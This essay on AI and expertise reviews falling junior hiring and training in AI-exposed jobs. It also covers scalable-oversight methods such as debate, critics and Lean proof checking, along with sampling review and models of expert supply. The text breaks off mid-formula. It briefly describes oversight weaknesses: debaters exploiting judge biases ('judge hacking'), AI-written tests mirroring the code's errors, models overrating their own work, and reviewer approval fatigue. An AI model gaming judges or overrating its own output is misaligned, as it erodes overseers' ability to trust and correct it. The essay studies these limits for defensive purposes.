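Students who are not put off by AI still need someone to hire them, especially in fields such as software, where people learn mostly through ordinary paid work.

### Why a firm may stop training people it will need

Suppose a software firm takes on a graduate for two years. The graduate's pay and senior colleagues' supervision time cost $240,000. Before AI, the graduate's code was worth $250,000, so the firm gained $10,000 even if the graduate then left. Now an AI system can write the same code for $150,000, so the graduate's work is worth no more than that to the firm, and the training has a net cost of $90,000. Over the following years, a trained engineer brings whichever firm employs them $160,000 more than they cost. Half of the trainees leave for a rival.

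| Average per trainee | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss during training | +$10,000 | −$90,000 |
| Later gain to the firm that trained them | +$80,000 | +$80,000 |
| **Total for that firm** | **+$90,000** | **−$10,000** |
| Later gain to rivals | +$80,000 | +$80,000 |
| **Total for all firms** | **+$170,000** | **+$70,000** |

With AI, firms as a group still gain $70,000 from each trainee, but the firm that does the training loses $10,000. Each firm would do better to hire people whom other firms have trained, which economists call free-riding. If every firm does this, there will soon be no trained people to hire. Rivals could also poach trainees before AI, but it mattered less because the juniors' work paid for their training.

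The firm would break even if 56% of trainees stayed, or if graduates accepted $10,000 less pay over the two years. But if only a quarter stayed, graduates would have to accept $50,000 less, which few people with student loans could afford. A shortage of engineers doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because it raises engineers' pay, so more of the $160,000 goes to them and less to the firm that trained them.

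In this example, firms need as many engineers as before, so the lost training is pipeline erosion. If AI also halved an engineer's later value to $80,000, even firms as a group would lose $10,000 on each engineer they trained, and they would be right to stop training.

### What Swiss recruiters planned to do

In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter (2026) tried to separate these two reasons for cutting training. They presented hypothetical automation scenarios to recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms, covering over 100 occupations.

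In a preregistered plan, *The Effect of Automation on Firm-Based Training*, Gschwendt, Schilter and Wolter (2024) proposed asking recruiters to imagine a forecast by their firm's own analysts for the occupation in which it trained apprentices. The analysts would expect no change for two, four or six years, after which machines would take over 20%, 40% or 60% of a trained specialist's tasks. Each recruiter would see three of the nine possible scenarios, chosen at random, and say how each would affect the number of apprentices the firm took on in the current year. Because the scenarios concern only future automation, a planned cut in apprentices would be anticipatory skill disinvestment by the employer.

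Firms planned to cut more training places when they expected machines to take over more of the work, or to do so sooner. The planned cuts were markedly larger in routine and AI-exposed occupations and at large firms. In a *Research statement*, Gschwendt calls the planned cuts "sizable" and adds two results that fit the example above. Firms that keep more of their apprentices after training cut fewer places, as one would expect if they receive more of the later gain. Firms that train apprentices because the apprentices' work is worth more than it costs react more strongly to early automation. Automation in two years would take over work that such a firm wanted its current apprentices to do, while automation in six years would come after they had finished.

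Gschwendt and Schilter found that less than a third of the average cut in training places is pipeline erosion, meaning the part of the cut that exceeds the fall in firms' need for people in the occupation. The rest reflects that lower need. Suppose firms with 100 training places plan to offer only 80, and expect to need 15% fewer specialists. If training followed need, they would still offer 85 places. Fifteen of the 20 lost places then reflect lower need, and the other five, a quarter of the total, are erosion.

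Real cases are harder to divide, because a small fall in need can justify a large cut in training. A firm with 100 specialists might train five people a year to replace those who leave. If it expects to need only 85 specialists in four years, it has to train five people over that period instead of 20. Its need falls by 15% and its training by 75%, without any erosion. Comparing the two percentages would therefore exaggerate erosion.

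The average of under a third is mildly reassuring because it suggests that firms mostly plan to stop training people they don't expect to need. But the share is substantially higher when machines take over many of the tasks, and in routine and AI-exposed occupations, which will produce the most AI output to check. A recruiter's estimate of need also covers only the work the firm expects to pay for, which may not include all the checking that would benefit customers.

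The answers are only plans. The scenarios also treat automation as certain, whereas real firms have to guess whether it will happen and may prefer to wait. The percentages are harder to interpret for small firms, because many have only one apprentice and can cut by 100% or not at all. Goller and colleagues found that the number of apprenticeship contracts in Switzerland did not fall after ChatGPT's release, so actual training has held up better than the answers might suggest.

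### Young Americans in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, and divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start, but they had 89, which is 19% fewer. About half of this 19% gap comes from growth in the other jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has continued to widen. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

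The gap comes from firms taking on fewer new juniors while keeping the ones they have. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. This pattern is older than generative AI. Gschwendt found that routine jobs in Switzerland declined between 1992 and 2018 mainly because fewer people entered them, rather than because more people left.

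Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap other than AI, but they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. Rising interest rates and the slump in technology hiring explain little of the gap. The difference between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI is about 18 percentage points. Adjusting for interest-rate exposure leaves this unchanged, and removing computer occupations barely changes it.

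Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation made more difference, reducing the 18 points to nine. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, in which case nine is the better estimate. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, and then the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

The pandemic also affects the choice of starting date for measuring changes in young people's employment. Their employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed until mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 came after late 2022 and are harder to explain as a return to normal.

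The best evidence that AI is involved comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Young workers' employment has fallen where people mostly use Claude to do tasks outright, but not in the same way where they mostly use it to help with their work. A one standard deviation increase in use for doing tasks outright goes with about 10% lower employment at ages 22 to 25, and the difference shrinks steadily with age. A general slump in graduate jobs would not easily produce this pattern.

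The gap may be smaller nationally than in ADP's payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference between the most and least exposed jobs was only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources give similar differences for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in exposed jobs grew relatively fast in the survey. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms, so some young people whom those firms did not hire may have found similar work elsewhere, such as programming at a hospital, where they can still advance to senior roles.

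Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compare firms instead of occupations in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using the résumés of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised jobs for people to integrate it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this work as also finding that fewer people enter junior roles.

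### Why the French and Canadian results differ

French records partly match the American ones. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

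| | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, United States | Full-time workers aged 22–25 at firms that use ADP | 19% fewer in exposed jobs than if they had kept pace with others |
| Banque de France, October 2026 | Permanent hires of young people, and total headcount | Hires down more in exposed jobs; headcount not discernibly lower |
| Statistics Canada, November 2026 | Hiring | No broad evidence of a substantial cut due to AI |

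The two French findings are compatible, because hiring changes much faster than headcount. Suppose firms normally replace a tenth of an occupation's workers each year, and then hire 10% fewer people. Headcount falls by only 1%, and if slightly fewer people leave, it doesn't fall at all. Young people are also a small part of most workforces (under 10% of the ADP sample), so a serious loss of trainees may barely affect total headcount.

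Canada may differ because other things reduced youth hiring at the same time. An earlier Statistics Canada paper, *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), lists the pandemic, rapid population growth through immigration, and trade tensions with the United States. These could have reduced hiring in jobs both more and less exposed to AI, which would make any effect of AI hard to see. AI may still have had an effect in a few occupations. The Bank of Canada sees little sign of a large effect on the labour market, but some signs that certain people have more trouble finding work in the most exposed occupations. The Institut du Québec reports in *Note de l'emploi août 2026* (2026) that young workers in information technology have lost jobs since ChatGPT's release, but it could not establish that AI was the cause.

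Comparing firms can produce the opposite result from comparing occupations. In a Banque de France (2026) survey of euro-area firms, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This may be because growing firms are more likely to invest in AI. Firms that use AI may also take business from firms that don't, and the jobs lost at those other firms would not appear in the adopters' figures. A firm can also grow while hiring mostly experienced people, so total employment is a poor guide to the number of training places.

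Employers' explanations don't settle whether AI is the reason they hire fewer juniors. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, notes that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. A firm that has stopped hiring juniors because orders are weak might likewise prefer to say it is preparing for AI.

### How much comes from employers and how much from students

Employers' decisions probably account for most of the loss of trainees in exposed jobs among Americans now in their early twenties. A 22-year-old graduate in June 2026 would typically have started college by autumn 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Some students later changed subject or applied for different jobs, but universities still awarded record numbers of computing degrees in 2025.

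Data on pay support this conclusion. If young people were avoiding exposed jobs, firms would have had to offer more to attract them, as in the obsolescence-rent model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between AI exposure and starting pay for young people. Software development may be an exception, because for a time young developers' pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' pay. That could mean that fewer young people wanted these jobs, or just that firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid juniors.

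Employers are not the limiting factor everywhere. In Swiss construction, one in four apprenticeship places stayed unfilled in summer 2025, according to Swissinfo.

The number of people a profession trains is limited by whichever is scarcer, training places or suitable applicants, as in radiology. No data could therefore divide a fall in trainees exactly between employers' cuts and students' fears. Suppose a profession has 100 places and 100 suitable applicants, then firms cut the places to 80 and fear of AI reduces the applicants to 90. The profession now trains 80 people. Reassuring students alone would leave the intake at 80, restoring the places alone would raise it to 90, and doing both would return it to 100.

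Students and employers also influence each other. A fifth of Swiss firms surveyed for the business federation economiesuisse's *Abnehmende Grundkompetenzen nach der Volksschule* (2026) said they were training fewer apprentices, or wanted to, because school-leavers' weak basic skills had made training more expensive. If able teenagers avoid office work because of AI, firms that train office workers may face the same costs and cut places even if they have no plans to automate. Employers' influence on students is easier to see, since students hear about graduates who can't find work.

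The balance between graduates and junior jobs in American programming may change from about 2029, when the smaller classes that entered in 2025 and 2026 graduate. Records of applications per junior vacancy would then help to show whether a shortage of applicants or of jobs is limiting how many people start in the field, but they would not reveal an equal fall in both. If graduates and junior jobs each fell by a fifth, the number of applicants per job would stay the same, but a fifth fewer people would be learning to become senior engineers.

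## How much expertise the oversight of AI needs

A shortage of senior engineers, radiologists or translators would harm the oversight of AI only if oversight needs people with that much training. Research on scalable oversight aims to reduce that need. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as a technique so reliable that overseers don't need experts, even when AI outperforms the best experts.

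### What each method asks of a person

The simplest method is AI-assisted review, in which a person questions an AI system about a piece of work until they feel able to judge it. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment asked for separate facts and definitions before the main question, so that a wrong answer would not sway them early on. They also restarted the conversation and asked again to see whether the answer changed, and they asked for quotations and looked them up. People don't need a degree to notice a contradiction or an invented quotation, but asking again won't reveal a mistake that the system makes every time.

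When an AI critic searches for faults, the person only has to decide whether each objection is sound. This is easier than finding the faults, but the person will probably miss any fault that the critic misses. People also have to supervise the critic. In a proposal called recursive reward modelling, they do so with the help of further critics.

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers over several rounds, and a person picks the winner. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Developers can also train the systems by rewarding whichever one wins, but the systems may then learn to exploit the judge's biases, a behavior researchers call judge hacking.

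Breaking a task into parts reduces how much each reviewer needs to know. Suppose an AI system writes a 600-page safety file for a new drug. A statistician can check the trial results and a pharmacist the doses, but someone still has to notice if the file leaves out interactions with a common medicine. Small error rates also add up. If the file has 50 parts and each reviewer is right 98% of the time, the chance that all 50 judgements are right is about 36%.

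### Early experiments with non-experts

Bowman and colleagues tested AI-assisted review with a design called sandwiching, in which the AI system is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. Participants try to get reliable answers from the system without expert help, and the researchers compare the results with an expert standard. One set of multiple-choice questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other covered 5,000-word stories, which participants did not have time to read in the five minutes allowed.

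| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with AI, pooling their votes | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assistant closed a little over half of the gap between individuals and experts on the exam questions, and slightly more on the stories. The expert score for the exams is a guess at what a committee of specialists would get. The expert score for the stories comes from people who had time to read them, so being an "expert" on that task takes only half an hour of reading.

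The researchers excluded one person from each group of five for doing too well without help. The person excluded from the exam group scored 84% alone, more than the other four scored when they had the assistant and pooled their votes. This is only one person's score, and the researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but it suggests that knowing the subject helped more than having the assistant.

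Participants with the assistant were also too confident. When their pooled answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was wrong about 19% of the time. The researchers showed them the correct answer after each question, an advantage that real overseers lack.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used similar story questions, but only the debaters could read the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. The estimated ceiling was 92.5%. When AI systems did the arguing, accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, too close to tell apart. Accuracy varied a good deal between judges. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, so weighing arguments may be partly a skill separate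 from knowledge of the subject.

Those judges had help that may not be available in technical fields. A debater can settle an argument about a story by quoting a line that anyone can understand, but a line from a cardiology textbook may not settle anything for a judge who is not a cardiologist. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate between strong AI systems helped weaker judges who could not see the source text. Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no information the judges lacked, debate was not consistently better than letting the judges answer directly.

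### Newer experiments, 2025–26

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. But most people already knew something about the pandemic, whereas overseers will often face topics they know nothing about.

Carro and colleagues chose ten such topics in science and technology, including mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They recruited people without expertise in these fields and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person judged one case, and the study collected 507 human judgements.

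| Correct answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, several judges voting | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly moved people towards the truth, but not very far. The percentages fit a group of 92 single judges, and with so few, 57.6% accuracy is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Voting was more accurate than single judges, and discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. Confidence was a useful but weak sign of accuracy, and a quarter of the judges who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 were wrong.

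Before reading any debate, AI judges did much better than people on these questions. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%. This comparison favors the AI models, because the researchers had deliberately included people with false beliefs. When they instructed the models to hold the same mixture of beliefs, accuracy fell to about 50%, and debate helped some models and not others. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly kept whichever belief the researchers had given it. With a true belief, it was right 91% of the time before the debate and 93% after, and with a false one, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%.

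Neither this experiment nor Bowman and colleagues' had specialists use the same method, so the results show how far assisted non-experts fall short of the right answer, but not how much better experts would do with the same help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines what a judge must be able to do, using AI models as judges on code and logic problems whose answers a program can verify. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the pairings where debate failed, judges did much less of their own checking once a critic took part. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and the rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

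This reduces the work of oversight, since one critique is quick to read. But checking an objection takes some knowledge of the field. An engineer who reads that two parts of a program can overwrite each other's data can check the code to see whether this is true. Someone who cannot read code has to take the critic's word for it, as the unsuccessful judges did.

Oversight also needs fewer people if they check only some of the cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters and an AI model checked factual claims. The model was more accurate than the raters when its confidence was high and less accurate when it was low, so dividing the claims by confidence gave better results than using either alone. Margondai and colleagues conclude from past experiments that simply combining a person with an AI system often produces worse results than the better of the two, so giving a person the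 last word on every case can do harm.

The division depends on the system detecting when it might be wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which language models reported 80–100% confidence whether or not they were right. Developers can derive better confidence scores from past results, but no one would check an error that still received a high score. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the related difficulty of helping people who can see the output of an AI system that is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". These people have good reason to agree with the system, even when it is wrong.

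### What a proof checker leaves to experts

Mathematics has the strongest substitute for expert judges. Lean is a computer language for writing theorems and proofs. Its checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from the ones before, so a person who trusts the checker does not have to work through the proof.

This can save years of reading. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, originally took about 100 mathematicians and 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents wrote a Lean proof of it in 24 days, in about 43.1 million lines of code. A person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need more than twenty working years to finish it.

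Somebody still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that statement. A mistake that made the statement true but too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

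The definitions that matter for Axiom's theorem fill about 5,600 lines, roughly one line in 7,700. An expert reading 100 lines an hour could finish them in a week and a half. According to Xena, though, nobody had yet claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. Lean reduces the hours of expert work far more than it reduces the knowledge required, since the reader has to understand both group theory and Lean.

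In practice, the Lean code released with a paper does not always prove the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than that, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been formally checked.

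In October 2026 OpenAI offered a larger result, a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions. Checking it took a committee of five outside experts. Early in November Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By 25 November they had accepted the result, but with two criticisms, which are set out in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

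The theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. OpenAI also had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. Lean could not have revealed either problem, because it contains no information about what physicists mean by "Yang–Mills theory" or who discovered what. A non-expert with an AI critic might have found the missing credit by searching the literature. Writing a stronger test seems much harder to delegate, because a person has to know which properties the theory must have.

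Experts may also have to work out what a correct theorem means in practice. In November 2026 Anthropic published results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) that the proofs are machine-checked in Lean. The main result is a quantum attack for which the computation needed grows much more slowly than expected as a quantity n increases. Cryptographers say the discovery is not a threat, although it sounds alarming for the new US encryption standards, which use lattices of this type.

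*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), explains why the standards survive the attack. Their stronger versions increase a different quantity while keeping n fixed at 256. Even against the weakest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer. The panel used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate how many operations it needs, but the experts had to know that this was the right calculation to make.

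The panel's recommendations also required judgment that no theorem could supply. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and advises users to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level that each application can support, and combine methods based on different mathematics. This advice weighs the drawbacks of stronger encryption against progress in attacks that nobody can predict. The panel published it two weeks after Anthropic shared the results, and could hardly have done so that quickly without people who already knew the field well.

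### Tests, outcomes and lighter review

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, but software tests do a similar job. An engineer writes down what a program should produce for certain inputs, and a computer can check every new version in seconds. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes experienced developers who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. If an AI system wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

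Observable outcomes can make expert opinion unnecessary. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and sees which does better. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that fifteen people with at least two years' experience of such tests predicted the results of 50 of them and were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right, and their confident predictions were no better. A company would learn nothing about these pages from having an expert approve the AI's choice, but it could run the test instead.

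Judging work by its results suits web pages because the results arrive quickly and a bad choice does little harm. A missed tumour may not show up for years, and a mistranslation in a contract may never be noticed. Someone also has to choose which result to measure. A page might sell more subscriptions by hiding the cancel button, and it would look like a success to anyone who checked only sales.

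When a mistake could hurt someone, overseers can review every decision at first and review fewer as the system builds up a track record. Suppose an AI system prescribes acne creams without a doctor's visit. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued, review those for the next 400 afterwards, and then check a weekly sample.

Those thresholds seem reasonable for acne cream but would be too low for riskier drugs. If physicians found no serious error in 500 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it was below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error. These figures assume that the physicians notice every serious error, and if they miss some, the true rate could be higher than the figures suggest.

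The saving also depends on the system staying the same. If a developer replaces its model every few months, physicians must either repeat the full review or rely on an older model's record. A weekly sample is also slow to reveal that a new version is worse. If the new version makes a serious mistake in 1 case in 500 and a physician checks 20 cases a week, the first mistake would take an average of 25 weeks to appear in the sample.

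### Work that people have to grade by hand

Research and analysis often can't be checked with a proof checker or against a quick outcome, so Epoch AI's staff had to grade the results by hand when they tried leading models on their own tasks. No model met the standard for employees on any task, but Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre at a contractor's level.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of automatically scored benchmarks, but Hong reports that Astra scored 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable. Writing about the earlier round, Hong and colleagues explain that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on these benchmarks. Grading real work takes more effort, but it tests whether a model can gather the context it needs and handle a messy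 task.

The faults that staff found would be hard for an outsider to see. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and were poor at picking out the key findings. Only someone who knows the existing ideas can tell that a proposal is not new. The models also rated their own output above better human work, so they would probably have given higher marks as graders.

Epoch's result is limited because the graders were judging systems that might one day replace them, and because their standard reflects one small organisation's taste. Even so, it is evidence that this kind of checking still took experts in late 2026. A model that met the standard next year would need less correction, but Epoch would still have to grade its work to find out.

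### A few top experts, or many?

Five people were enough to assess the Yang–Mills proof, which might suggest that society needs only a small number of very good experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a way to apply their judgement to more AI answers than they could grade themselves. Several experts apply a written standard to the same answers without seeing one another's decisions. If they disagree too much, senior experts look for what is unclear in the standard and revise it. The developers then test whether an automated judge makes the same decisions as the experts. If it does, it can grade any number of answers.

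This procedure tests whether experts agree, not whether they are right. The practitioners who predicted A/B test results did no better when they pooled their votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. An automated judge trained to copy them would have reproduced those mistakes. The procedure should work best in fields where experts get regular, accurate feedback on their decisions.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output may overwhelm overseers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code had grown while people made fewer review comments per line. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner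 code, but some developers say they have stopped reading the code. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Reviewers who try to keep up may get tired and approve things without looking, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. An AI agent that asks permission at every step needs someone who can assess each step as an expert would, often faster than anyone can read. Adding less qualified reviewers would produce more approvals but would not necessarily catch more errors.

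The two views disagree mainly about how much of the work people need to see. Write the hours of expert time needed each year as

H = F·c + V·s·t

where F is the number of different kinds of task, c is the time experts spend on standards and tests for each kind, V is the number of AI outputs, s is the share that a person must review, and t is the time per review. Suppose a company's AI produces a million outputs a year, people review 2% of them, and each review takes fifteen minutes. Reviewing then takes 5,000 hours, or about three full-time experts. If output grows tenfold, the company needs thirty experts, unless it can safely cut the share to 0.2%, in which case three are still enough.

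Proof checkers, tests and confidence scores all reduce s, and they work best on large numbers of similar cases. For routine prescriptions or product descriptions, a few experts who set the standards and handle the exceptions could well be enough. The case for relying on a few experts is weaker for varied work, because F grows along with V. If checking each of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers took two specialists a week each, the total would be about thirty working years. Thirty mathematicians could not simply do it in a year, because few would know enough about each other's subjects. Douglas and colleagues have already said they cannot promise to review every Yang–Mills submission they receive, and they plan to recruit more experts.

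Losing a given number of experts could therefore affect oversight much more in some fields than in others. A country with thousands of dermatologists could lose many of them and still have enough to check a sample of acne prescriptions. Losing a handful of people who understand a particular kind of encryption, or who can read both Greek and Chinese, might leave nobody to write the tests.

Reviewers can also save time by sampling varied work. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick an important experiment or software change at an AI company and question the people responsible, who have to explain it without AI help. If the staff cannot explain it, work that depends on it stops until they can. A few audits could reveal a general loss of understanding without anyone reading all the code. But auditors who knew less than the staff could not tell a good explanation from one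 that merely sounded confident, so this method would need fewer experts, but each would have to know just as much.

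## How the number and skill of qualified overseers change over time

Oversight can weaken because a field has fewer experts or because each expert gets worse at finding errors. The number of experts changes over decades, as people train and retire, but their skill can change within months.

### A field of one hundred experts

Suppose a field has 100 experts, who each train for ten years and then work for 30. About 3.3 of them retire each year, and the same number of newly trained people replace them. Then the number of people who start training falls by 30% and never recovers. For ten years the field still has 100 experts, because everyone who qualifies in that time started before the drop. After that, 3.3 experts still retire each year but only 2.3 qualify, so the field loses one expert a year for 30 years.

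| Years after the cut | Experts, permanent 30% cut | Experts, 30% cut lasting five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 95 | 95 |
| 20 | 90 | 95 |
| 30 | 80 | 95 |
| 40 | 70 | 95 |
| 45 | 70 | 100 |

A five-year dip therefore leaves the field about five experts short for a generation, until the missing people would have retired. Early in a permanent decline, the average experience of the remaining experts rises. In year 20 they have worked for about 16 years on average, up from 15, because the missing people would all have been recent recruits.

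Retirement can change these figures much faster than recruitment. If everyone worked three years longer, the field would still have 100 experts in year 20 despite the permanent cut. If everyone retired five years earlier, it would lose about 17 experts at once, more than the cut removes in its first 25 years. AI could delay retirement or hasten it. Older radiologists might stay on for the high pay, as older teamsters seem to have done. But experienced translators are already refusing to correct machine output, and experts in other fields might leave if that became their whole job.

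The ten-year delay applies only to people who never start training. If 30% of those already in training also quit, the number of experts would start falling the next year and reach 90 by year ten. Cuts in junior posts also affect the number of senior experts sooner than school-leavers' choices do, because the people affected have already finished part of their training.

### Whether future recruits matter if AI changes quickly

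Someone who expects rapid progress in AI could object that these losses come too late to matter. A student who avoids a field in 2026 would otherwise have qualified around 2036. By then AI systems may check their own work better than people can, or badly checked AI may already have done its worst damage.

For the first ten years, the objection is right about people who have not started training. After that, its strength depends on the chance that checking will still require experts. If that chance is one in three in 2046, the expected loss from the permanent cut that year is three experts out of 100, instead of ten. Such a loss would matter mainly in very small fields. Short timelines also make the skill of today's experts more important, because no others will be available in the next few years.

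One reply is that demand for checking is already growing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a company's capacity to review code does not grow just because its AI agents write more of it. Suppose the AI output that needs checking grows by 20% a year. After ten years, each expert would have six times as much to check, even though the cut in recruitment would not yet have reduced the number of experts. After twenty years, each expert would have 38 times as much to check if there were still 100 experts, and 43 times as much if there were 90. This growth is a good reason to worry about oversight but a weak reason to worry about students' choices, since no realistic increase in recruitment could keep up with it.

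Students' choices matter more if, as output grows, better tools reduce the share that people have to review at about the same rate. The field would then still need about 100 experts in 2046, and having only 90 would leave it about 10 short.

Some kinds of checking can also expand without new trainees. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give the example of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Submissions rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025, but the number of reviewers more than doubled in the first year of a rule that required people who submitted papers to review other submissions. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, grew by only 32%, so the average number of submissions per chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. ICLR could find more reviewers quickly because many people already had relevant training. The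 figures don't measure how well the new reviewers did.

### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model what happens when AI makes work cheap faster than people can make checking cheap. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) They number tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. For task i, the cost of having AI do the work and the cost of having a person check it are

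c_A(i) = i/K

c_H(i) = w·t(i)/S

where K is computing power combined with the knowledge AI systems can draw on, w is a person's wage, t(i) is how long a mistake takes to show up, and S is the stock of human experience. A compiler can reveal a programming error in milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up may take years to fail. Firms automate a task if c_A is below the wage, and they can afford to check it if c_H is below a budget B.

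As K grows, the cost of automation falls towards zero. The cost of checking falls only if mistakes show up sooner, experts become more experienced or their wages drop. If w and B are 1, S is 0.6, and t is spread evenly between 0 and 1 regardless of how hard a task is to automate, people can afford to check 60% of tasks.

| | Cheap to automate | Affordable to check | Automated and checkable | Automated but too costly to check |
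|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (K = 0.4) | 40% | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| K doubles | 80% | 60% | 48% | 32% |
| K doubles and S falls by 30% | 80% | 42% | 34% | 46% |

Firms may use AI for the tasks in the last column anyway if they bear only part of the harm from mistakes. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "hollow economy", in which output looks high on every measure but much of it does not do what people wanted.

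In the model, experience changes at the rate

dS/dt = T_m + T_s − d·S

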